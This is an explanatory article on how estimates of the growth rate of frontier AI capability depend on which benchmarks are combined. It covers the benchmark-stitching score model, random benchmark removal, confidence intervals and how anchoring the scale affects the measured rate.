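# How far estimates of frontier AI progress depend on which benchmarks are included: random removal and confidence intervals

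## How benchmark scores become a growth rate

Estimates of how fast frontier AI improves usually start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. A model's result on a benchmark is normally a percentage, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. Each benchmark is informative for only a short time, so analysts combine dozens of them into a single capability score for each model. They then pick out the models that had the highest score when they were released and fit a straight line to those scores against release date. The slope of the line is the growth rate.

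The growth rate depends partly on which benchmarks the analyst combined, and another analyst might reasonably have chosen different ones. Analysts can use random removal to test how much this choice matters. They drop a fixed share of the benchmarks at random, redo the whole calculation, and repeat this many times to see how much the growth rate changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on a growth rate they had estimated from 38 benchmarks. The paper is joint work by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

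### Why no single benchmark shows a long trend

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when they score in the middle of its range. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both get 0%, even if the gap between them is large. Similarly, two strong models can both score close to 100%. Ho and colleagues give an example of each. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's far more recent o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning from 2019.

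A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score near the maximum. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, though some take only months. Most benchmarks therefore saturate too soon to measure a trend over four or five years on their own.

The solution is to link easy and hard benchmarks through models tested on both. If a model does very well on an old benchmark and only moderately on a new one, comparing its scores shows roughly how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the old benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as a model tested only on the new one.

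### The score model

Ho and colleagues do the joining with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is an AI model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability score and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how quickly results on the benchmark rise with capability, and it is steeper when the tasks are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the predicted score is 50%.

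GPT-4o's predicted score on WinoGrande is easy to compute by hand. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0 by convention, which fixes the scale's unit and zero point. They estimate the capability of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 1.77. The term inside the curve is then 1 × (1.77 − 0) = 1.77. Since e^(−1.77) is about 0.170, the predicted score is 1/1.170, or roughly 85%.

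The table below repeats this calculation for five models, using the capability scores that Ho and colleagues estimated. The last column applies the equation to an invented benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.5.

| Model | Capability score | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
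| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The 0.37-unit gain in capability from o1 to GPT-5 raises the score by 2 or 3 percentage points on WinoGrande and by 36 on the harder benchmark, where the first three models score nearly the same. Averaging raw percentages would therefore give a poor measure of progress, because the size of a gain would depend mostly on how hard each benchmark was for the models being compared.

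The equation can also be used to work out capabilities and difficulties from scores, which puts models that took different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark with slope 1 and difficulty 0. The logistic curve reaches 88% at about x = 2, so X has a capability of 2. If X also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 2 as well. Suppose model Z has a result only on the hard benchmark, where it scores 73%. If the slope there is also 1, Z's capability is one unit above the difficulty, at 3. Model Y, which scored 50% on the easy benchmark, has a capability of 0. Z is therefore three units better than Y, even though no benchmark has results for both.

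The hard benchmark's slope was given in the example, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it. This takes at least two shared models of different capability, and many more than two because real results are noisy. The common scale therefore depends on overlap, the extent to which benchmarks have results for the same models.

### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Models have about 7 scores each on average and benchmarks about 35, though the coverage is uneven.

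The scores come from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch ran a handful of the benchmarks itself under a consistent set-up, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It gathered the other scores from outside sources, where the prompts and supporting software often differ between models. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link benchmarks and their capability estimates tend to be erratic. They also left out systems built around a single benchmark. Where a model had several results under different settings, they kept the highest. Their main analysis starts in 2023 because Epoch has data on only a few earlier models.

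The fit estimates 253 numbers from these 1,324 scores, or about one number for every five scores. The numbers are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two values that the WinoGrande convention fixes in advance. The fit uses least squares, adjusting all the numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues add a small penalty on large parameter values, with a strength of 0.1. Without a penalty, the fit could not determine the difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scored 0%, because any sufficiently high value would match the scores.

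Even with the penalty, the newest benchmarks provide too little information, because most models score near the bottom, on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks as a result. The fit is decent elsewhere. The fitted curves account for 86% of the variation in the scores, and the mean squared error of 0.0098 corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% gives almost the same accuracy, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter little for prediction. The fit usually takes a few seconds, so it is practical to repeat it a hundred times with different benchmarks.

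### Frontier models and the fitted line

The analyst uses release dates only after the fit, to pick out the frontier models. A frontier model is one with the highest capability score of any model released up to its release date. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 with a score of 2.09, does not qualify because o1 came out two months earlier and scores 2.28. Restricting the line to frontier models excludes the many small and cheap models, whose scores would reflect what companies chose to release more than how far the best systems had advanced.

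The growth rate is the ordinary least-squares slope through the frontier models:

growth rate = Σ(t_i − t̄)(C_i − C̄) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where t_i is the release date of frontier model i in years, C_i is its capability score, and the bars mark averages. A model's influence on the slope grows with the distance of its date from the average date, so the earliest and latest frontier models count for most. The latest ones are also the ones that score near the top on the older benchmarks, and the evidence on how good they are comes mainly from the harder part of the collection.

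Ho and colleagues find a growth rate of 0.55 units a year. The unit has no natural meaning, but GPT-5 on its highest setting scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, which is about a year of progress at this rate. Ho and colleagues also compared their scores with the evaluation organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. On the fitted relation between the two, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, so the time horizon doubles roughly every four months.

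### What the interval around 0.55 covers

Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units per year for the growth rate, which is wide enough to matter for forecasts. They extend the trend three years, to October 2028, and get a gain of about 1.65 units; the ends of the interval would give 1.35 and 2.0. For comparison, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05 units.

Ho and colleagues do not state how they computed this interval. For a closely related line in the same paper, on algorithmic progress, they used the standard regression method, which takes the slope and goes a certain number of standard errors to each side. The standard error is

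s / √Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where s is the typical vertical distance between the frontier models and the line. The interval is narrow when the models lie close to the line, when there are many of them, and when their dates span a long period. So it measures the scatter of the models about the line. The capability scores enter the sum as if they were exact, and nothing in it reflects the possibility of a different set of benchmarks.

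If an analyst repeatedly drew fresh data in the same way and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true growth rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.45 and 0.67. This 95% rate also holds only if the method's assumptions do, and it accounts only for the variation that a fresh draw would bring. In a regression like this one, a fresh draw means new frontier models scattered independently about the same line. Real frontier models do not quite fit that description, since each is on the list only because it beat all the earlier ones.

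When Ho and colleagues added back the roughly 100 scores from before 2023, the growth rate fell to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The new estimate is below the entire original interval, though neither calculation contains a mistake. Each interval takes its starting year as given, so it doesn't reflect how much the estimate would change with a different one. The same is true of the choice of benchmarks.

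### The rate in 2026

Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, a model's score can shift a little when new results are added, even if its own results have not changed.

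Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data at April 2024 and found about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Based on the two models that set the ECI scale, one unit in Ho and colleagues' paper equals roughly 24 ECI points, so their 0.55 units a year would be about 13 ECI points. That conversion is rough, and their trend line covers an earlier period.

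The 14-point growth estimate is based on 13 frontier models, the last of them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, less than a point short of the frontier. Its score has a 90% interval of 158.9 to 164.7. A slightly different set of benchmarks could reverse the order of these two models, and the trend line would then be fitted to 14 models. Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate accounts for some of this uncertainty. To calculate it, Epoch AI refits both the index and the trend on 500 resampled versions of the data, so the capability scores vary between refits as well as the trend line.

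### Why the choice of benchmarks matters

Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that capability is a single number, though they acknowledge that one number cannot capture what a model can do. If it could, the choice of benchmarks would matter much less, because any reasonably large set would measure the same thing and only the noise would differ. Their prediction errors show patterns that a single number misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicts. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models do worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models tend to do better. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension behind the scores. It corresponds to strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common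 among Claude models.

Including more coding benchmarks would therefore raise the Claude models' scores, and including more image-based benchmarks would raise the Gemini models' scores. Either change could affect which models count as frontier models and the slope of the line fitted to them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their fit is sensitive to which benchmarks they included, but the regression interval does not measure this sensitivity. To estimate it, they refitted their statistical model on 100 random selections of the benchmarks.

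## Running the check step by step

From each of the 100 refits, Ho and colleagues recorded the growth rate and the range of capability scores from the weakest model to the strongest, regardless of release date. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 they had found with all the benchmarks, and the 95% interval across the 100 selections ran from 0.43 to 0.64. They do not report results for the range.

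Ho and colleagues describe the check in one paragraph, which says only that they removed "some fraction" of the benchmarks. Their summary on Epoch AI's website doesn't give a number either. This makes the interval hard to interpret. If they removed 4 of the 38 benchmarks each time, any two selections had about 30 benchmarks in common, and an interval as wide as 0.43 to 0.64 would mean that the estimated growth rate depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. If they removed 19, two selections had only 9 or 10 in common, and the same interval would be reassuring.

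Anyone repeating the check has to choose the share and settle several other details. The full procedure is:

1. Fix the benchmark pool and save a copy of the data.
2. Choose how many benchmarks to remove.
3. Pick that many at random and delete their scores.
4. Drop the models that now have too few scores.
5. Refit all the capability scores, difficulties and slopes together.
6. Pick out the frontier models again.
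7. Fit a line through them.
8. Record the growth rate and the details of the fit.
9. Go back to step 3 until there are enough draws, where a draw is one pass through steps 3 to 8.

### Defining the pool

The check starts with an exact, dated list of the benchmarks in the pool. Ho and colleagues fitted 38 benchmarks, but they list 39 in their data appendix and 41 in a later one, which adds BoolQ and MCBench. Their data stop at 17 November 2025, a day before Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI has kept adding results since then, and its *Overview* says the ECI combines 41 benchmarks. An analyst who downloads the newest data will start from a different growth rate, so it is important to save a copy of the data before the first draw.

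Under the selection rules in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, benchmarks should be diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. They also need scores between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards that give models Elo ratings, as in chess. Random removal never adds a benchmark, so every draw contains only benchmarks chosen under these rules.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, although the questions would be the same. Splitting also affects the random removal. If the analyst removes half the pool each time, a benchmark with one entry is absent from half the draws, but a benchmark with two entries is completely absent from only about a quarter. The check would then understate how much the growth rate depends on that benchmark. Merging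 near-duplicates into one entry avoids this. Versions that differ a lot in difficulty are better left separate, since they provide information about different models.

### Choosing how many benchmarks to remove

If the analyst removes only a few benchmarks, each fit is almost as good as the original, but the selections are so similar that the estimated growth rate barely changes between them. The analyst then has to multiply a small spread by a large factor to estimate the uncertainty for the full pool. Removing many benchmarks makes the selections differ more but leaves much less data in each one.

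Models in Ho and colleagues' data have an average of 7.4 scores each, and a model needs at least four to stay in the fit. The table gives the chance that a model still has at least four after a draw, for models that started with 4, 7 or 12 scores. It assumes that every benchmark is equally likely to be removed.

| Benchmarks removed, out of 38 | Average scores left per model | Started with 4 scores | Started with 7 scores | Started with 12 scores |
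|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 | 63% | over 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 28% | 94% | over 99% |
| 19 | 3.7 | 5% | 50% | 96% |

Removing half the benchmarks is severe for these data, because the average number of scores per model falls below the four-score minimum and a typical model has an even chance of dropping out. Removing about a quarter is a reasonable starting point, because most models with an average number of scores stay in and two random selections of benchmarks still differ noticeably. Running the check again with 4 and 19 benchmarks removed shows whether the conclusion depends on the share removed. If the spread at 19 is still much larger after rescaling, the cause is probably too little data.

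The simplest way to draw a subset is to remove the same number of benchmarks at random each time. Tossing a coin for each benchmark would also remove half on average, but the number removed would range from about 13 to 25, so some fits would have far less data than others. A third method sorts the benchmarks into old and new and removes the same share of each. This protects the comparison between early and recent models, but it also excludes the lopsided selections that another analyst might have made, so the spread will usually be smaller. Removing a fixed number from the whole set is the better default, with the sorted version as a supplement if many fits fail.

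### Models with too few scores

After each draw, the analyst can reapply the four-score minimum or keep every model from the original fit. Reapplying the minimum reproduces what someone who started with the smaller pool would have done. Keeping every model holds the list of models constant, but some capability scores will then depend on only one or two results. With 19 benchmarks removed and all 179 models kept, the fit would estimate 215 numbers from about 662 scores, or about three scores per number instead of the original five.

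Ho and colleagues do not state which option they chose. In a separate test that kept all the benchmarks, they varied the minimum number of results a model needed to be included. One version set the minimum at three. Capability scores were similar overall, but a lower minimum produced more outliers, meaning models whose scores were much higher or lower than expected.

That is fairly good evidence that the exact minimum matters little when the pool is complete. It is weaker evidence about random removal, which also takes results away from well-covered models. Outliers also affect the growth rate more than the overall picture. A single model with a score far too high becomes a frontier model and keeps later models off the frontier until one beats it.

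Epoch AI has since tightened the rule. Its *Methodology* now requires a model to have at least four normalized scores between 0.1 and 0.9, though a model that qualifies keeps all its other scores too. A strong model might have five scores above 0.9 on old benchmarks and four in that range on new ones. It would fail the rule if a draw removed any of the four new benchmarks. If the draw removes 10 benchmarks, the model therefore has a 28% chance of staying in, the same as a model with only four scores in the table.

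Small models are at particular risk for a different reason. Epoch AI explains in the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it tends to evaluate frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller models is less complete. Small models never enter the trend line, but losing them can still affect it, because they help establish how hard one benchmark is compared with another, and the frontier models' scores depend on those difficulties.

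Dropping models also reduces the number of results on each benchmark. After checking the models, the analyst should therefore remove any benchmark with only a few results, then repeat both checks until neither removes anything more.

### Refitting when benchmarks lose their links

The refit should estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes again, along with the models' capabilities. Reusing the difficulties and slopes from the full pool would be faster and more stable, but the results would vary too little because the full fit derived those difficulties partly from the benchmarks that the draw removed.

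The most serious damage occurs when no models remain that were tested on both old and new benchmarks. In the earlier example, X was the only model tested on both the easy benchmark, like Y, and the hard one, like Z. X's results gave a difficulty of 2 for the hard benchmark and therefore a capability of 3 for Z.

Now suppose that X drops out. Z's 73% still means that Z is one unit above the hard benchmark, but the scores no longer reveal how much harder that benchmark is than the easy one. A difficulty of 2 and a capability of 3 predict exactly the same result as a difficulty of 10 and a capability of 11. Only the penalty on large values can now choose between them. Assume that it applies to the squares of the values, is too weak to disturb the fit to the scores, and leaves the hard benchmark's slope at 1. The fit then minimizes

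D² + (D + 1)²

where D is the hard benchmark's difficulty and D + 1 is Z's capability. The minimum is at D = −0.5, so Z's capability is 0.5. Z's lead over Y, whose capability is 0, has shrunk from three units to half a unit, although neither model's score has changed. The hard benchmark also comes out as easier than the easy one. In real data, weak links would probably have a milder form of the same effect, pulling new models toward old ones and lowering the growth rate.

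A complete break is unlikely with 179 models, but there can be few links between old and new benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's research blog, describes a larger dataset that includes human test-takers and eight older question-answering benchmarks with no results for any model released after mid-2024. Most models tested on those eight already scored around 90%. These models can be compared with the current frontier only through other benchmarks, and a draw can remove several of those benchmarks at once.

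The same post shows how scarce data can make a fit unstable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated four separate skills for each test-taker from about six scores. At first, repeated runs on the same data gave different answers. The runs agreed on the four skills only after the lab assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that new releases within a model family tend to improve. Even then, 4 of the 10 runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently.

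A fit with one capability per model is much less prone to this problem, but it is still sensible to rerun any draw with an unusual growth rate from several starting values. Adding the assumption about model families would be a poor remedy, because in the lab's version the expected gain is larger after a longer gap between releases. This would build some progress into the scores whose growth the analyst is trying to measure.

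Epoch AI's current fitting method handles weak links differently from the penalized one. It is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty instead of a single best value. It starts by treating all values within very wide limits as equally likely, so a weak link should appear mainly as a wide interval. Either method can be used for the check, but the analyst should use the one that produced the original growth rate, because switching would mix the effect of removing benchmarks with the effect of changing the method.

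Even when the links hold, removing a benchmark affects some models more than others. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

For a model with an ECI near 145, one extra point raises the expected ARC-AGI score by about 5 percentage points and the WeirdML score by about 2. At 160, the gains are 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. If both benchmarks were equally noisy, removing ARC-AGI would do more harm to estimates for mid-2025 models, while removing WeirdML would do more harm to those for the best models of 2026. In practice, their noise differs. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses Epoch AI's public code to combine slope, difficulty and noise into a curve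 showing how precisely a benchmark measures models at each capability level. Such curves can help explain why certain random draws of benchmarks give erratic scores for the newest models.

### Picking the frontier models and fitting the line

Each draw needs a new list of frontier models, because small changes in the scores can alter which models qualify. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5 Pro joined the frontier by scoring 150.3 against GPT-5's 150.0, and o3-pro joined with a lead of less than half a point over o3. Keeping the original list would show how much the scores of the models on it move, but would miss the changes in membership that another choice of benchmarks would also have produced.

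The set of frontier models can change considerably with little effect on the growth rate. Before rounding, the growth rate since September 2024 is 14.2 ECI points a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from late September 2025, scores 143.8, well below the frontier, but its 90% interval extends up to 157.8. If a refit raised its score to 157.8 and left the other scores unchanged, four later models would no longer be on the frontier. The growth rate would rise only to 14.8, because Qwen3-Max's release date is near the middle of the period.

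A much smaller change near the end of the period affects the growth rate almost as much. Suppose GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, falls below the minimum number of scores. The standard GPT-5.5, which came out the same day and scores three points lower, would take the Pro model's place, and the growth rate would fall to 13.6.

Analysts may want to keep poorly measured models off the frontier, because choosing the highest scores favors models whose scores are too high by chance. For its forecasts, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included only models with sufficiently precise estimates and certain frontier releases it had marked in advance. It then picked the frontier again for each plausible set of scores. Such a rule reduces the influence of outliers, but it can exclude the newest models, which often have few results. The analyst should choose the rule before looking at the growth rates.

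The line must use the same starting date and formula in every draw. If the most recent frontier models drop out, the line will cover a shorter period, and its slope may differ because progress was slower or faster in the months left out. Recording each draw's first and last release dates makes such cases easy to find.

### How many draws are enough

A 95% interval taken directly from the draws leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of growth rates. With 100 draws, that is two or three at each end, so the reported lower limit of 0.43 would depend on a few unusual selections. There is an 8% chance that none of the 100 draws falls among the lowest 2.5% of growth rates from all possible selections.

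A normal approximation gives a rough idea of the error. An interval from 0.43 to 0.64 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.054, since the distance between the limits is 2 × 1.96 standard deviations. The standard error of an estimated percentile is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / f

where p is the percentile as a proportion, n is the number of draws, and f is the height of the probability curve at that percentile. For the lower limit, p is 0.025 and f is about 1.1. With 100 draws, the square root is 0.0156, and the standard error is about 0.014. A second run with different random selections could easily put the lower limit at 0.41 or 0.45.

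With 1,000 draws, about 25 growth rates lie beyond each limit and the standard error falls to about 0.0045, so the limits are reliable to roughly the two decimal places that Ho and colleagues report. More draws make the limits more precise but do not systematically narrow the interval, because the selections still differ as much as before.

The median is more stable. Its standard error is about 0.007 with 100 draws, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.55 could easily be chance or rounding, and is not evidence that removing benchmarks lowers the growth rate. With 1,000 draws, the standard error would be about 0.002, small enough to detect a consistent shift of 0.01.

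Each penalized fit takes five seconds, so 1,000 draws take less than an hour and a half on one processor, and several processors can share the work. An analyst using this fit has little reason to stop at 100 draws. Epoch AI's Bayesian method needs far more computation because each fit runs at least 14,000 sampling steps. An analyst who has time for only 100 of those fits could calculate the limits from the standard deviation instead. That would reduce the standard error of each limit from 0.014 to about 0.009 if the growth rates follow a normal distribution. A histogram of the draws will show whether that assumption is badly wrong.

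### What to save from each draw

A list of growth rates is enough to calculate the interval, but not to explain an extreme result. The other information takes little space.

| What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The random seed and the benchmarks removed | Whether extreme growth rates tend to occur when a particular benchmark is missing |
| The models dropped, and the number of scores left for each of the others | Whether an important model disappeared or has too little data |
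| The number of models that each pair of benchmarks has in common | Whether old and new benchmarks lost their links |
| All fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes | Whether the fit gave a benchmark an implausible difficulty |
| The fitting error and the results from other starting values | Whether the fit failed or has more than one solution |
| The frontier models, with their dates and scores | Whether the list or the period covered changed |
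| The growth rate and the total range of capability scores | Whether the whole scale stretched or shrank |

For a Bayesian fit, the analyst should also save the sampler's diagnostics. Epoch AI requires every fit to meet three diagnostic standards. There must be no divergences, which are numerical failures in the sampler. The samples for each estimated number must carry as much information as at least 400 independent samples. R̂, a statistic that is close to 1 when separate runs of the sampler agree, must be no higher than 1.01. If a fit misses these standards, Epoch AI runs it again with more samples.

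Suppose one draw gives a growth rate of 0.30 when most are near 0.54. The analyst can first check the total range. If it has shrunk in the same proportion, the unit of the scale has probably changed, and the draw may contain no evidence of slower progress. If the range is normal, the analyst can compare the frontier models with those in the full fit. A missing recent model would explain a change in the period covered. If the same models are present but the recent ones have unusually low scores, finding that few models were tested on both old and new benchmarks would suggest that the penalty is the cause.

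The analyst should not discard a draw just because it gives a low growth rate. The analyst should also keep draws that fail outright in the records and report how many there were. Failures are most likely when a draw removes benchmarks that link many models, so leaving out failed draws would hide the selections that the estimate depends on most.

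## Keeping the scale fixed when benchmarks are removed

A refit on fewer benchmarks can give a different growth rate even if it describes the same progress. Benchmark scores show how models compare with one another, but they do not determine how large one unit of capability is or where zero lies. The analyst has to set both by convention and use the same convention for every random subset of benchmarks. Otherwise, the spread in growth rates across subsets reflects differences in the unit as well as in measured progress.

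### Why the scores leave the scale open

Ho and colleagues describe two ways to change the fitted numbers without changing any predicted score, which depends only on α_b(C_m − D_b). One is to double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, so that the doubled difference and the halved slope cancel. The other is to add the same constant to every capability and difficulty, which leaves the difference unchanged.

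The table applies both changes to the invented benchmark from the earlier example.

| | Original fit | C and D doubled, α halved | 10 added to C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark slope | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Benchmark difficulty | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Capability of o1 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 12.28 |
| Capability of GPT-5 | 2.65 | 5.30 | 12.65 |
| Predicted score of o1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Predicted score of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
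| Growth rate, units a year | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

Someone who saw only the growth rates in the first two columns would think progress was twice as fast in the second. The shift in the third column doesn't change the growth rate, because the slope of a line depends only on differences between capability scores. The zero point matters only for comparing a single model's score across draws.

The penalty on large values does favor one unit over the others, but the favored unit depends on how many benchmarks there are. Suppose that the penalty adds up the squares of all the fitted numbers. Dividing the capabilities and difficulties by k and multiplying the slopes by k changes the total to

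k²Σα² + (ΣC² + ΣD²)/k²

which is smallest when k⁴ = (ΣC² + ΣD²)/Σα². If a draw removes 19 of the 38 benchmarks and no models, Σα² falls by about half. The other sum falls by only about 9% if capabilities and difficulties are of similar size, because it loses 19 terms out of 217. The best k is then 16% higher than before, and a growth rate of 0.55 becomes 0.47 although the evidence about progress is the same.

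A convention based on the whole pool has a similar weakness. Epoch AI fits its Bayesian version on an internal scale where the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to 1. If steep benchmarks are removed, the remaining slopes have to be rescaled to multiply to 1, which changes the unit. If the natural logarithms of the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about the value implied by Epoch AI's prior, removing 10 of 41 benchmarks at random typically changes the unit by about 4%. The published scores avoid this problem because Epoch AI converts them to a different scale after fitting.

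### Using a benchmark as the anchor

Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's slope to 1, so a one-unit gain in capability multiplies a model's predicted odds on WinoGrande (the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by e, or about 2.7. At 0.55 units a year, the odds grow by a factor of 1.73 each year, enough to take a model from 85% to 91%.

The convention works only if WinoGrande is in every draw. If the removals were chosen at random from all 38 benchmarks, WinoGrande would be missing from 26% of draws that remove 10 and from half of those that remove 19. Giving another benchmark a slope of 1 in those draws would change the unit. Substituting the invented benchmark, for example, would multiply every capability by 4 and make the growth rate 2.2. The simplest solution is to choose the removals from the other 37 benchmarks.

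Ho and colleagues do not say whether they kept WinoGrande in all 100 random selections. In a separate test that compared two halves of a smaller set of benchmarks, they did add the anchor to both halves, and they repeated the comparison with about 20 different anchors. The unit probably did not change by a factor of two or four in many of the random draws, because the interval would then be much wider than 0.43 to 0.64. But a change of 10% or 15% could easily go unnoticed. The code is public in Epoch AI's benchmark-stitching repository, where anyone reproducing the interval can check how the draws treat WinoGrande.

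Even a protected anchor can introduce error. WinoGrande's slope is fixed at 1, but the fit must still estimate how its scores relate to those on other benchmarks, and an error in that estimate stretches or shrinks every capability gap. If two models score 80% and 90% on WinoGrande, the logistic curve puts them 0.81 units apart. If the stronger model had scored 92%, the gap would be 1.06 units, or 30% more.

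The real fit uses many models, so two percentage points on one result would matter much less. WinoGrande is still an awkward choice for measuring recent progress, because its predicted scores for o1 and GPT-5 are above 90%, where small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in capability. The reported scores also come from the models' developers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

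The scale also depends on how the analyst treats guessing. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so random guessing gets about 50%. Epoch AI now rescales such benchmarks so that guessing counts as zero, which turns scores of 80% and 90% into 60% and 80%. This widens the gap between the two models from 0.81 units to 0.98. Either treatment works, but the analyst must apply the same one in every draw.

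Each refit re-estimates how WinoGrande relates to the remaining benchmarks, so some of the spread in growth rates across subsets comes from variation in the scale's unit. Ho and colleagues' interval implies a standard deviation of about 10% of the median growth rate. If the unit had a standard deviation of 6% and varied independently of everything else, the remaining standard deviation would be about 8%, because the squares of independent standard deviations add (6² + 8² = 10²).

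To see how much the anchor contributes, one can rerun the check with a different protected benchmark and compare the spreads as percentages of the median. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a reasonable candidate because Epoch AI runs it in-house and has tested many of the same models on its other in-house benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also tried different anchors on the full pool, and the capabilities and difficulties usually changed very little. They show the variation as error bars but don't give a growth rate for each anchor. They must have put the results on a common scale before comparing them, since setting a new anchor's slope to 1 would normally change the unit.

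With the full data and no penalty, changing the anchor only relabels the scale, so the capabilities would be identical after conversion to a common scale. The small differences in this result probably come mostly from the penalty. They do not show how much the unit moves when a quarter of the benchmarks are removed.

### Using two models as the anchor

The published ECI scale avoids reliance on any one benchmark by fixing two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Epoch AI converts every other capability with a straight-line formula:

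ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Epoch AI applies the formula separately to each set of plausible values from its Bayesian fit, so the two anchor models have no uncertainty. The interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The convention also fixes a rate of progress, although Epoch AI does not present it that way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June 2024 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and each was at the frontier when it was released. The releases are 1.13 years apart, so the frontier rises by 20/1.13, or 17.7 points a year, between them. This rate is the same for any choice of benchmarks that keeps both models in the fit and ranks GPT-5 higher.

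Random removal on this scale can therefore make the growth rate look steadier than it is. In the extreme case, the line is fitted to only the two anchor models and one model released halfway between them. The middle model's date equals the average date, so its score doesn't affect the slope. Every draw gives 17.7 points a year, and the subset spread is zero, however much the middle model's score or the size of the gap on the WinoGrande scale varies between draws.

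If a line extends beyond the period between the two anchor models, fixing their scores moves the variation to the rest of the line. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart. Suppose the frontier gains another 0.50 units in the year after GPT-5. Suppose also that a draw removes several benchmarks on which GPT-5 did especially well, which shrinks the gap between the anchor models to 0.63 units but leaves the later gain at 0.50.

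| | Full pool | After the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, WinoGrande scale | 0.74 a year | 0.56 a year |
| The following year, WinoGrande scale | 0.50 a year | 0.50 a year |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, ECI scale | 17.7 a year | 17.7 a year |
| The following year, ECI scale | 11.9 a year | 15.9 a year |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate, both scales | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The draw seems to slow progress in the earlier period on the WinoGrande scale and to speed it up in the later period on the ECI scale. The average rate over the two periods combined falls from 0.63 to 0.53 units a year on the WinoGrande scale but rises from 15.0 to 16.8 points a year on the ECI scale. Both results describe the same refit, so an analyst who reports only an absolute growth rate could reach opposite conclusions depending on the scale.

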